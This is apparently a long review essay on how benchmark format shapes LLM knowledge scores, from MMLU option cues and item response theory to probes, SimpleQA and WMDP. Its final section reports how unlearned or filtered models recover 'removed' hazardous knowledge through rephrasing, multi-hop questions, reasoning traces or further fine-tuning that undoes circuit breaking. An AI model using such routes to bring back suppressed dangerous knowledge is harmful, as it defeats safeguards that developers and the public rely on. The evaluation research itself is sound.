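Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-response performance when models had to reason before seeing the options and then answer with a single letter. Almost every model did better when it could reason with the options in view, even after the team subtracted what it could get from the options alone. The team couldn't run the test properly on most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. Reasoning can be turned off at that point in Qwen3 models, which benefited more from the options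 than any of the non-reasoning models.

These gaps are weak evidence about recall of single facts. Raman and colleagues graded free responses by checking for equal numbers or equivalent formulas, which left out most questions with answers in words. They also graded strictly, marking a number wrong if it had extra digits that were incorrect. A model can check a mathematical answer against each option, as in the example above, but nobody can check an answer such as "Canberra" this way without knowing the fact.

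### Replacing the right answer

Another way to test reliance on the options is to remove the right one. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. On MMLU in English, accuracy changed as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Original options | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
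| o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy. After the substitution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth among these five, while DeepSeek-R1-70B rose from fourth to second.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models answer from memory rather than by reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% suggests another cause. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers note that "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom correct, so a model may have learned to avoid it. A low score after the substitution could therefore come from avoidance of the phrase, a habit of choosing the least bad option, or missing knowledge.

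Recent models still sometimes choose an option when none is correct. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) warned models in the prompt that there might be no valid option and that choosing an invalid one would lose them a point. Even on questions they had reliably solved when the right option was present, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time and GPT-5 mini 12.8%. The models evidently knew the answers, so this kind of test partly measures willingness to reject all the options.

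### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues removed the options and had a second model compare each free response with the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. They checked it against human grades for 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice results agreed with the graders much less.

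A set of mathematics problems allowed the most precise study of the disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with correct grading was 0.26 for multiple choice and 0.97 for a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters. In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and correct grading, the model being tested got the multiple-choice question right but the free-response question wrong.

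On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best model in the study got 60%. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while several open models fell. R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, although it is apparently the same model that lost the least on MMLU in the *None of the Others* experiment. Handling a substituted option and producing an answer without options seem to be different skills, so neither ranking is definitive.

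Answer matching doesn't suit every multiple-choice question, because many don't make sense without their options ("Which of the following...") and others have several correct answers. After removing these, Chandak and colleagues had fewer than half of the questions left, with a larger share from science and mathematics. Shortcuts also explain only part of the drop in accuracy, since seeing the right answer can help a model recall a stored fact.

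### Does a no-CoT test remove the option cues?

Mostly it hides them. The best evidence comes from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, because Balepur and colleagues gave the same models only the options, once with reasoning and once without. Reasoning significantly improved the scores in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 of 36 when the models also saw the question. Here are the MMLU results without the question for the six models with exact published scores, in per cent:

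| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Average | 42.5 | 44.5 |

The models beat chance by an average of 19.5 points with reasoning and 17.5 points without it, so they kept about nine tenths of their advantage. Without the reasoning text, however, a tester could not see how they chose their answers.

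Raman and colleagues found a larger difference. Reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than non-reasoning models when both were given only the options. But these were different models, so differences in their training may explain the gap.

No-CoT settings probably reduce one kind of help from the options, because a model that can't write out its reasoning has less opportunity to try each option in an equation or go back over the list after a failed attempt. This should matter most on questions with calculations, and may matter less for recent models, since they can do several steps internally.

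These results suggest a tougher version of the guessing correction. If a model that doesn't know an answer still gets it right 42.5% of the time, then a score of 85% means that it knows

$$K = \frac{0.85 - 0.425}{1 - 0.425} \approx 74\%$$

of the answers, compared with 80% under blind guessing. This is only a rough estimate. Cues may help less on questions that the model doesn't know, because using them often takes some knowledge of the subject. Still, running a test once without the questions is cheap, and the result is a more realistic baseline than 25%.

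### Multiple choice as a test of recognition

Multiple choice can still be useful for measuring knowledge. People can often recognise a name they can't produce, and most would say they knew it in some sense. Models are similar, as the experiments on recall showed. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models failed to recall 26–34% of facts when they answered directly. A free-response test without reasoning would count all of these facts as missing, although the models had stored most of them.

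*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning a model on a specialised subject. The model's score on TriviaQA's free-response questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its multiple-choice scores on MMLU and on MedMCQA's medical questions held steady or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so these results don't prove that the model could still recognise the answers it no longer produced, but the drop on TriviaQA alone isn't enough to conclude that training erased them.

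The better format depends on what the tester wants to know. Free responses are closer to how people use these models. In their position paper, Balepur and colleagues estimate that only 7.2% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to judge or compare something. If the tester wants to know whether the weights contain a fact at all, picking the right option is arguably better evidence, provided that the options don't give the answer away.

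One way to ensure this is to write questions in pairs that share the same options but have different answers. In the position paper's example, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which increases moisture. A model that uses only the options has no basis for answering the two differently, and if it gives the same answer to both, it gets exactly one right. In an earlier experiment with such pairs, Balepur and Rudinger found no sign that models owed their high rankings on commonsense questions to cues in the options. This is some evidence that models that can answer without the question don't necessarily ignore it when it is provided.

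## Can a test separate what a model knows from how well it reasons?

A test can partly separate the two if it includes questions about each fact on its own as well as questions that combine the facts. Researchers have also used statistics from existing tests to look for separate abilities, designed tests that need only recall, and checked whether models store facts that they fail to produce. All of these methods help, but they don't all use the same definition of "knows".

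### Item response theory

A percentage score counts every question equally. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, starts from a table of who got which question right, and estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ji} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

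Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. For example, if a question has difficulty 0 and two models have abilities of 1 and −1, their chances are 73% and 27% when $a_i$ is 1, and 88% and 12% when $a_i$ is 2.

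The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't separate knowledge from reasoning by itself. Researchers can give each model two scores instead, but they usually decide in advance which questions depend on which ability. A question's "difficulty" also means only that models tend to get it wrong, whatever the reason.

### An audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the formula to the answers of 1,000 open models on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. They conclude that MMLU mixes separable abilities and mainly rewards recalling facts. The answers come from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which scored MMLU from the models' probabilities. Because no model wrote out any reasoning, the study can only detect reasoning that models do internally.

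To look for two abilities, Paquin and Jain used one value of $\theta$ for the 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for the remaining 10,889. Across models, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. This is reliably below 1, and the two-ability version was better at predicting answers that they had held back. But the difference is very small. A correlation of 0.965 means that the abilities share $0.965^2 \approx 93\%$ of their variance. The gain in prediction was 243.6 units of log-probability over 703,696 answers:

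$$\frac{243.6}{703{,}696} \approx 0.00035 \text{ per answer}$$

That is like giving the model's actual answer a probability of 60.02% instead of 60%. A few models do stand out, such as Qwen2-72B, which did much better on the STEM questions than expected from its other results.

The high correlation shows that STEM and non-STEM scores put most models in nearly the same order when the group ranges from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters. It doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability, because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Shoe size and vocabulary would also be strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14, because both increase with age.

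Subject area is also only a rough proxy for reasoning. Paquin and Jain point out that College Biology counts as STEM but needs a lot of recall, while Formal Logic counts as non-STEM. Moral Scenarios, where CoT helped GPT-4o a lot, is also non-STEM.

They therefore also measured nine features of each question's text, including the longest chain of logical operations, the rarity of the words and the share of words that belong to names. Together, these explain 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. This is less damning than it sounds, because most of the difficulty isn't visible in the text at all. A small language model that read the question and its options explained only 12.7%, and simply knowing the subject explained 13.5%. (Features of the options explained about twice as much as features of the question. Questions were harder when a wrong option closely resembled the right one.)

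The results for individual features are a bigger problem for the paper's conclusion. If STEM questions tested reasoning and the others tested recall, longer logical chains should matter more in STEM. The estimated effect was almost the same in both groups, at 0.060 units of difficulty per unit of chain length in STEM and 0.062 outside it. Only one of the nine features, the share of names, had a reliably different effect in the two groups after the strictest statistical correction. A higher share of names made questions harder in STEM but not elsewhere. Paquin and Jain introduced this feature to measure how much factual retrieval a question demands, so by their own definition, retrieval demands matter more in STEM. They suggest that names act as extra constraints on the reasoning in STEM questions and as helpful context in the others. That is possible, but a name in a science question could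 just as well point to an obscure fact.

The chain measure may also be too crude to detect reasoning. After controlling for length, its correlation with the number of calculation steps in GSM8K's school mathematics problems was only 0.155. With the same control, it didn't track difficulty on a set of competition problems.

The claim that MMLU favours retrieval rests partly on the fact that 78% of its questions are non-STEM. Paquin and Jain also found that 11 of the 50 best models overall (22%) drop out of the top 50 when only the 19 STEM subjects count. But when they picked 19 subjects at random, an average of 22.4% dropped out, so the STEM ranking differs from the overall ranking about as much as a ranking on 19 random subjects does.

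Guessing can easily distort results like these, as one of Paquin and Jain's analyses shows. At first, long logical chains seemed to lower the scores of capable models much more than those of weak models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity. But simulated data without this effect gave a correlation of −0.90, because weak models can hardly fall below the guessing rate of 25%, which makes their scores look stable. When Paquin and Jain built the guessing rate into the formula, the effect remained but was small.

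The audit is decent evidence that MMLU measures more than one ability, but weak evidence that the main one is retrieval. The small gains from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU's factual subjects are better evidence that retrieval is the main ability, because they come from changing how much a model can reason rather than from comparing subjects.

### Tests that ask for a single fact

A simpler approach is to write questions that require no reasoning. One question in SimpleQA Verified is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. The answer is 25, which a model can't work out by reasoning. Haas and colleagues used a model to label the test's 1,000 questions, and it classed 3.7% as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as multi-step.

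When the test appeared in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with a score of 55.6. Newer models have done better on the original SimpleQA, from which the questions come. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects published results, gives these scores for February 2026:

| Model | SimpleQA score (%) |
|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 |
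| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 28.0 |

These figures are second-hand, but the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to the 55.1 that Haas and colleagues measured on the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.2, in the last row, can reason at length but does badly on rare facts. A test like this can evidently detect a difference between models that an overall MMLU score might not show.

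A test of factual knowledge also picks up differences in how willing models are to answer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified on new models, reports on its page for the test (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when it saw only the question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku 4.5 therefore couldn't have scored above 18%, however many of the facts it had stored. On 27 August 2026, Epoch started adding an instruction that calls the test a "guessing game" and asks for a best guess. Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its older scores.

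The official score doesn't remove this problem. It is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of all questions that the model got right, $c$, and the share it got right among those it attempted. If it attempted a share $t$, this simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot c \cdot (c/t)}{c + c/t} = \frac{2c}{1 + t}$$

A model that attempts every question and gets 50% right has a score of 0.5, and so does a model that attempts 40% of the questions and gets 35% of all the questions right. The second model either knows less or is more cautious, and the score doesn't show which. Epoch instead reports the plain percentage of correct answers.

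*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test designed to reward caution. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its index runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as this suggests, a model with 40% right and 60% wrong gets −20, while a model that answers only 25% of the questions, all correctly, gets 25. When the test came out, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 4.8. The index is useful for deciding how far to trust a model, but it is even further from a count of stored facts. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, includes a later version in the main index on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, which lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests.

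These scores don't estimate how much a model knows in general, because the test writers preferred questions that models got wrong. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. They also removed 809 questions whose source websites restrict the use of their content by AI developers. A model may know less about the content of such sites, which the test can't detect. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short answers also get their facts right in long ones.

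A model may also reason before answering a single-fact question. In the *Thinking to Recall* experiments, reasoning consistently raised scores on SimpleQA Verified, so anyone publishing a score needs to state whether reasoning was enabled.

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to produce it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) narrows this down a little. Every answer in its recall test, FACTS Parametric, has explicit support in Wikipedia, so a model has probably seen the fact in training, though it may not have stored it.

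### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

Researchers can find knowledge that a model doesn't state in its answers by looking inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out*, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. Another model marked every answer as right or wrong.

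They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given way of scoring answers, it is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The study compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the probability the model assigns to the answer itself or to the word "True" when it judges the answer. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's activity while the model processes a question and an answer. The probe's training data came from other questions and excluded the test facts.

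One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The right answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs when ranked by those probabilities, and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

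The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it found 40% more knowledge than the best external score, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it.

That 9% is harder to interpret than the average gap. It amounts to about one in six of the questions that the models always failed. A random ranking would put the right answer first just as often if there were only five wrong answers, but almost never if there were a hundred. The probe might also use surface cues, such as the word "Volvo" in the question. But its training should have biased it against answers the model was unlikely to give, because its examples of right answers were mostly the model's first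 choices, and its examples of wrong ones came from more random sampling. The consistent gap across models and question types is stronger evidence that the models store more facts than they output.

Probes need access to a network's internal activity, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. Calderon and colleagues instead used only models' answers to measure whether they had stored facts, with the passage-completion test described in the first section. They tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts, with eight answers to each question. They turned reasoning off for this test because a model might otherwise work out a fact rather than recall it.

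They then sorted the facts into five profiles:

| Stored? | Recalled? | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, without thinking | Direct recall |
| Yes | Only with thinking | Recall with thinking |
| Yes | No | Recall failure |
| No | Only with thinking | Inference without encoding |
| No | No | Encoding failure |

A plain accuracy score counts recall failures and encoding failures alike, but the two change differently as models grow. Between the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and the largest, with 27 billion, the share of encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%. Recall failures became more common over much of that range, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored. For the strongest models, obscurity mostly affects recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones. It directly recalled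 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the rest. Then $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts would count as stored but only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ as known, even though all six are equally hard. In practice, the results for one fact tend to be correlated, so the definitions alone would create a smaller gap. They also can't explain the difference between popular and obscure facts, since the same definitions apply to both.

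The passages, which average 116 words, could help the model guess some facts that it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but the storage test may still count some good guesses as stored. With thinking off, the models recalled but failed to complete less than 0.5% of facts, so the test seems to miss few facts that a model can readily recall.

### Testing the parts of a question

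These studies separate storage from recall, but separating knowledge from reasoning also requires questions that need both. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which was 30 years. A tester can ask for each birth year separately, then ask for the gap with and without CoT. If the model gets both birth years right but the gap wrong, a missing fact probably isn't the cause.

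Studies of multi-hop questions have used parts of this design, for example by counting only the questions where a model knows both facts. Its advantage is easiest to see with two models that have the same score. In this example, all the results are invented. Two models each answer 1,000 questions that combine two facts, as well as the 2,000 questions about the single facts:

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B |
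|---|---|---|
| First fact right on its own | 600 | 950 |
| Second fact right on its own | 650 | 940 |
| Both facts right | 450 | 900 |
| **Combined question right, no CoT** | **400** | **400** |
| – where both facts were right | 380 | 390 |
| – where at least one was wrong | 20 | 10 |
| **Combined question right, with CoT** | **470** | **900** |
| – where both facts were right | 440 | 880 |
| – where at least one was wrong | 30 | 20 |

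Both models score 40% without CoT, but that score alone doesn't show how they differ. Model A has both facts for only 45% of the questions, but when it has both, it combines them 84% of the time (380 out of 450). Model B has both facts for 90% of the questions and combines them only 43% of the time (390 out of 900).

More generally, if $k$ is the share of questions where the model knows both facts, $m$ is how often it combines known facts correctly, and $s$ is how often it gets the answer right anyway, the score is

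$$\text{score} = k\,m + (1-k)\,s$$

For Model A, this is $0.45 \times 0.844 + 0.55 \times 0.036 \approx 0.40$. For Model B, it is $0.90 \times 0.433 + 0.10 \times 0.10 \approx 0.40$. The mix of errors also differs. Of Model A's 600 wrong answers, 530 involve a missing fact and 70 a failure to combine known facts. Of Model B's 600, 90 involve a missing fact and 510 a failure to combine known facts.

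With chain-of-thought (CoT), both models combine known facts 98% of the time, so Model B's score more than doubles while Model A's rises by only 7 points. More training data about the subject would help Model A, while Model B would benefit mainly from writing out its reasoning before answering.

CoT can also help a model recall a single fact, so some of its benefit on a combined question may come from better recall rather than better reasoning. To check this, the tester should also ask the single-fact questions with CoT. If Model A then gets both facts right on 480 questions instead of 450, the 30 combined questions it answered correctly despite missing at least one fact without CoT may reflect better recall, not lucky guesses.

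One answer per question isn't enough to classify individual facts as known or unknown. A model that gives the right birth year in 90% of attempts will sometimes get it wrong, and the tester would then count the fact as unknown. Sampling eight answers and requiring a majority, as Calderon and colleagues did, makes this much less likely. The questions about single facts must also ask for each fact in the direction the combined question needs, since a model may recall a fact in one direction only. They should be free-response questions, because answer options would let the model recognise a fact it couldn't have recalled unaided.

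Even so, an apparent failure to combine facts can hide a problem with recall. For example, the second fact may be stored in too early a layer for the network to use after finding the first. The design can show that the failure occurs between the parts, but not whether to call it a gap in usable knowledge or a weakness in reasoning. It also needs questions with clear parts. A chess problem or a medical vignette may draw on dozens of facts, and two experts might list different ones.

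### What should count as knowing?

Behind these disagreements is a choice about the word "knows". It could mean that a model produces the fact at once, that it can produce it with effort, or that it has encoded the fact somewhere in its weights. For the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the three meanings give quite different totals on the same 2,150 facts:

| Meaning of "knows" | Share of facts known |
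|---|---|
| Produces it at once | 66–74% |
| Produces it at once or after thinking | 88–89% |
| Has encoded it | 95–98% |

A no-CoT test uses the first meaning, which suits someone who wants to know what a model will say in a quick reply. But it also counts answers the model has worked out as knowledge. A model that stores both birth years and subtracts them internally would correctly give the age gap between Watts and Terry, even if it had never stored that number.

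The second meaning is closer to how people talk about each other. Most of us would say that somebody who needs a minute to remember a name still knows it. But it is hard to decide how much effort to allow. A person who lists cities until one happens to be the capital of Australia doesn't know the capital, so it seems reasonable to require that the model can also tell which of its answers is right. In *Inside-Out*, the models' 1,000 attempts included a right answer for about 44% of the questions, but even the probe could pick one out for only about 24%.

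The third meaning fits a researcher studying what training puts into the weights, but it can be very generous. A model that completes a sentence only when it sees the preceding hundred words may be like someone who can recite a line of a song only by starting from the first verse. Nwadike and colleagues would call this memorisation, which they define as near-exact reproduction of text a model has seen before. They use "comprehension" for factual associations that survive rewording, and Calderon and colleagues' four questions are the better test of that.

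There is probably no single right choice, but a tester can report all three numbers instead of choosing. According to Calderon and colleagues, running the full set of questions on a frontier model costs about \$500.

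## What do these scores show about dangerous or deleted knowledge?

A multiple-choice score can show that a model has become worse at picking out facts on a hazardous subject, but not, by itself, that the model has lost those facts or that a model that still has them could help anyone do harm. Safety researchers use such scores anyway, mainly because the tests are inexpensive to run and anyone can reproduce the results. Recent studies have found that the conclusion can change a lot with the format of the test.

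### The WMDP benchmark

Developers can try to keep a subject out of a model by filtering texts about it out of the training data. They can also train a finished model further until it seems to have lost the subject, which researchers call unlearning. Both methods require a test that developers can run on many versions of a model.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published an automatic test of hazardous knowledge at a time when most such tests were private and manual. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote its four-option questions at a total cost of over \$200,000. According to *ICCU* (2026), the set now has 1,273 questions in biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

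Publishing a list of dangerous facts would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to such facts, borders on them or forms a component of them. To check whether these questions work as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works, although a test of two models on 122 questions is too small to rule out a difference of several points.

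WMDP is usually scored zero-shot and by letter only. Li and colleagues took the most probable of A, B, C and D as the answer, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) still describes the scoring as picking the most probable option. CUT, the unlearning method Li and colleagues developed, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model lost much of its accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, so CUT had also removed harmless introductory material.

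Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. They don't think a model with a high score is necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Later work supports their caution about high scores but gives reasons to doubt that a low score indicates missing knowledge.

### Three versions of one test

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of biological threats. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One saw all of the training data. For the "strong filter" models, the team removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8–9% of the documents. For the "weak filter" model, they used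 a classifier to put some of the flagged documents back in the last stage of training.

Researchers distrusted WMDP-Bio because a rule that always picks the longest option gets 46% on it. Three models that saw only the options, without the questions, got between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, which left 868 "robust" questions.

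Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three models at answering from the options alone, got 54.67% of the 1,273 questions right that way, or about 696. Without the 405, that leaves about 291 of 868, or 34%. The other two models drop to 27% and 29%. The robust set is therefore much harder to answer from the options alone, at least for these models, but some clues remain.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version without visible options, in which they scored the text of each option separately and corrected for its length. They had to leave out 197 questions that make no sense unless the model can compare the options. The results, in per cent:

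| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 robust | Options hidden (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

(The paper's tables differ from each other by up to 0.7 points on the robust set.)

Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model is 27.8 points above chance on the full benchmark. The strong filter removed 12.9 of these points, or 46%. On the robust questions it removed 8.5 of 18.2 points, or 47%. Excluding the easily gamed questions therefore lowered every score but hardly changed the share that the filter removed. When the options were hidden, however, the strong filter removed the whole advantage over guessing.

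The strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 discarded questions by 24 points. Filtering should not have removed a rule like "pick the longest option", which needs no biology, so the unfiltered model was probably answering many of these questions partly from knowledge.

It is hard to say which version measures knowledge most accurately. The filtered models may have used general biology to eliminate options on the robust questions, so those scores may overstate what they know about threats. But the version with hidden options can miss knowledge that a model has. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets 64.6% on the robust questions and only 46.3% with the options hidden. Gemma 3 4B scores 8 points higher than the unfiltered model on the full benchmark, but the two score the same when the options are hidden. A score at chance with the options hidden is therefore good evidence that a model's knowledge is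 weak, but not that it has none.

The team did rule out one other explanation, that filtering had removed so many exam-style texts that the models no longer understood the format. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to these as well. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

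The format also affected which safeguard looked best. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text, did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. Neither result predicted how long either safeguard's effect would last. Further training on unrelated, harmless text soon undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

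### Filtering and free-response answers

A multiple-choice test stops being informative once models score at chance, as an experiment with medical knowledge shows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside documents.

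On two medical exams, the models scored near chance with either kind of filtering, so the exams could not show which kind worked better. The researchers then asked the models common health questions in free-response form and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Filtering tokens made the answers about ten times less correct, while filtering documents had a milder effect. Rathi and Radford also estimated how much computation ordinary training would need to match the filtered models at predicting medical text. For the largest models, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used with token filtering, or about 1/30 of that used with document filtering.

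*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. According to the paper, results with medicine do not show that the same trends hold for truly hazardous knowledge or for larger models.

### When unlearning breaks the model

Free-response tests can also mislead, because a model that can no longer write sensibly will fail them whatever it knows. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. They measured how often a free response implied the correct answer, which was 70% of the time for the original model.

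Two of the methods look about equally good on multiple-choice questions. The model scored 28% after NPO, which trains it to make hazardous texts less probable, and 27% after RMU, which pushes its internal activity on such texts towards a random direction. In free responses, the model still gave the correct answer 16% of the time after RMU but only 2% after NPO.

NPO caused general damage to the model, so these scores don't show that it deleted more knowledge than RMU did. After NPO, the model gave all four answer letters similarly low scores and tended to produce malformed text, such as one repeated fragment. Its MMLU score was 46%, compared with 60% after RMU. Fan and colleagues therefore added tests of mathematics and instruction following, which reveal such damage.

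Unlearning methods that teach a model to refuse tend to look worse on multiple choice, probably because a model trained to say "I don't know" still gives some letter the highest probability. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) forces the model to pick a letter, so it can't lower its score by abstaining. The paper also records how often the model ranks the correct option last. A model that knows nothing would do this about a quarter of the time. A model that does so much more often must still recognise the right answer in some way, since it is avoiding it. A score well below 25% is therefore a warning that the model may still have the knowledge, rather than evidence of especially thorough deletion.

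A careless scoring rule can hide what a model has memorised. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined a rule that accepts an answer if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. With the options hidden, a model scored 87% on one set of image questions. It still scored 84% after the researchers replaced the correct letters in the answer key with wrong ones. Under this rule, the researchers would have concluded that their models had never memorised the material the models were supposed to forget.

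### Low scores that understate what a model knows

Rewording a question is often enough to bring back a fact that seemed deleted. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearned models made many errors on the questions used in unlearning but far fewer on rephrased versions. The models also appeared to have forgotten more when tested with true/false questions than with multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, after most of the unlearning methods it tested, questions that needed several facts recovered "removed" knowledge more often than direct questions did.

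*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports the worst result across direct, indirect and reversed questions, rephrasings and prompt formats. This measures deletion better than an average does, because a model that reliably gives the fact under even one wording hasn't lost it.

A no-CoT test also misses stored facts that a model can recall only by reasoning, like those in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that after unlearning, a reasoning model's final answers on WMDP suggested the knowledge was gone, but the reasoning before them still contained sensitive content, which a tester who scores only the answer letter would miss.

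A model may not need to have stored the knowledge if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant passage in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. A low closed-book score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform when people use it with a search tool.

### High scores that overstate the danger

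Some WMDP questions test facts that nobody would want a model to forget. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, since they covered ordinary computing knowledge. The model in that study started with 58% on the benchmark. If it kept this accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

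$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

So even a perfect deletion should leave the score about 5 points above chance. If the model knew all 20 harmless answers, the score would be 37%. The same calculation gives about 28% for Zephyr-7B, which scored 24.9% after CUT. The difference is small, but it suggests that CUT deleted too much, as does the drop in MMLU's computer security score.

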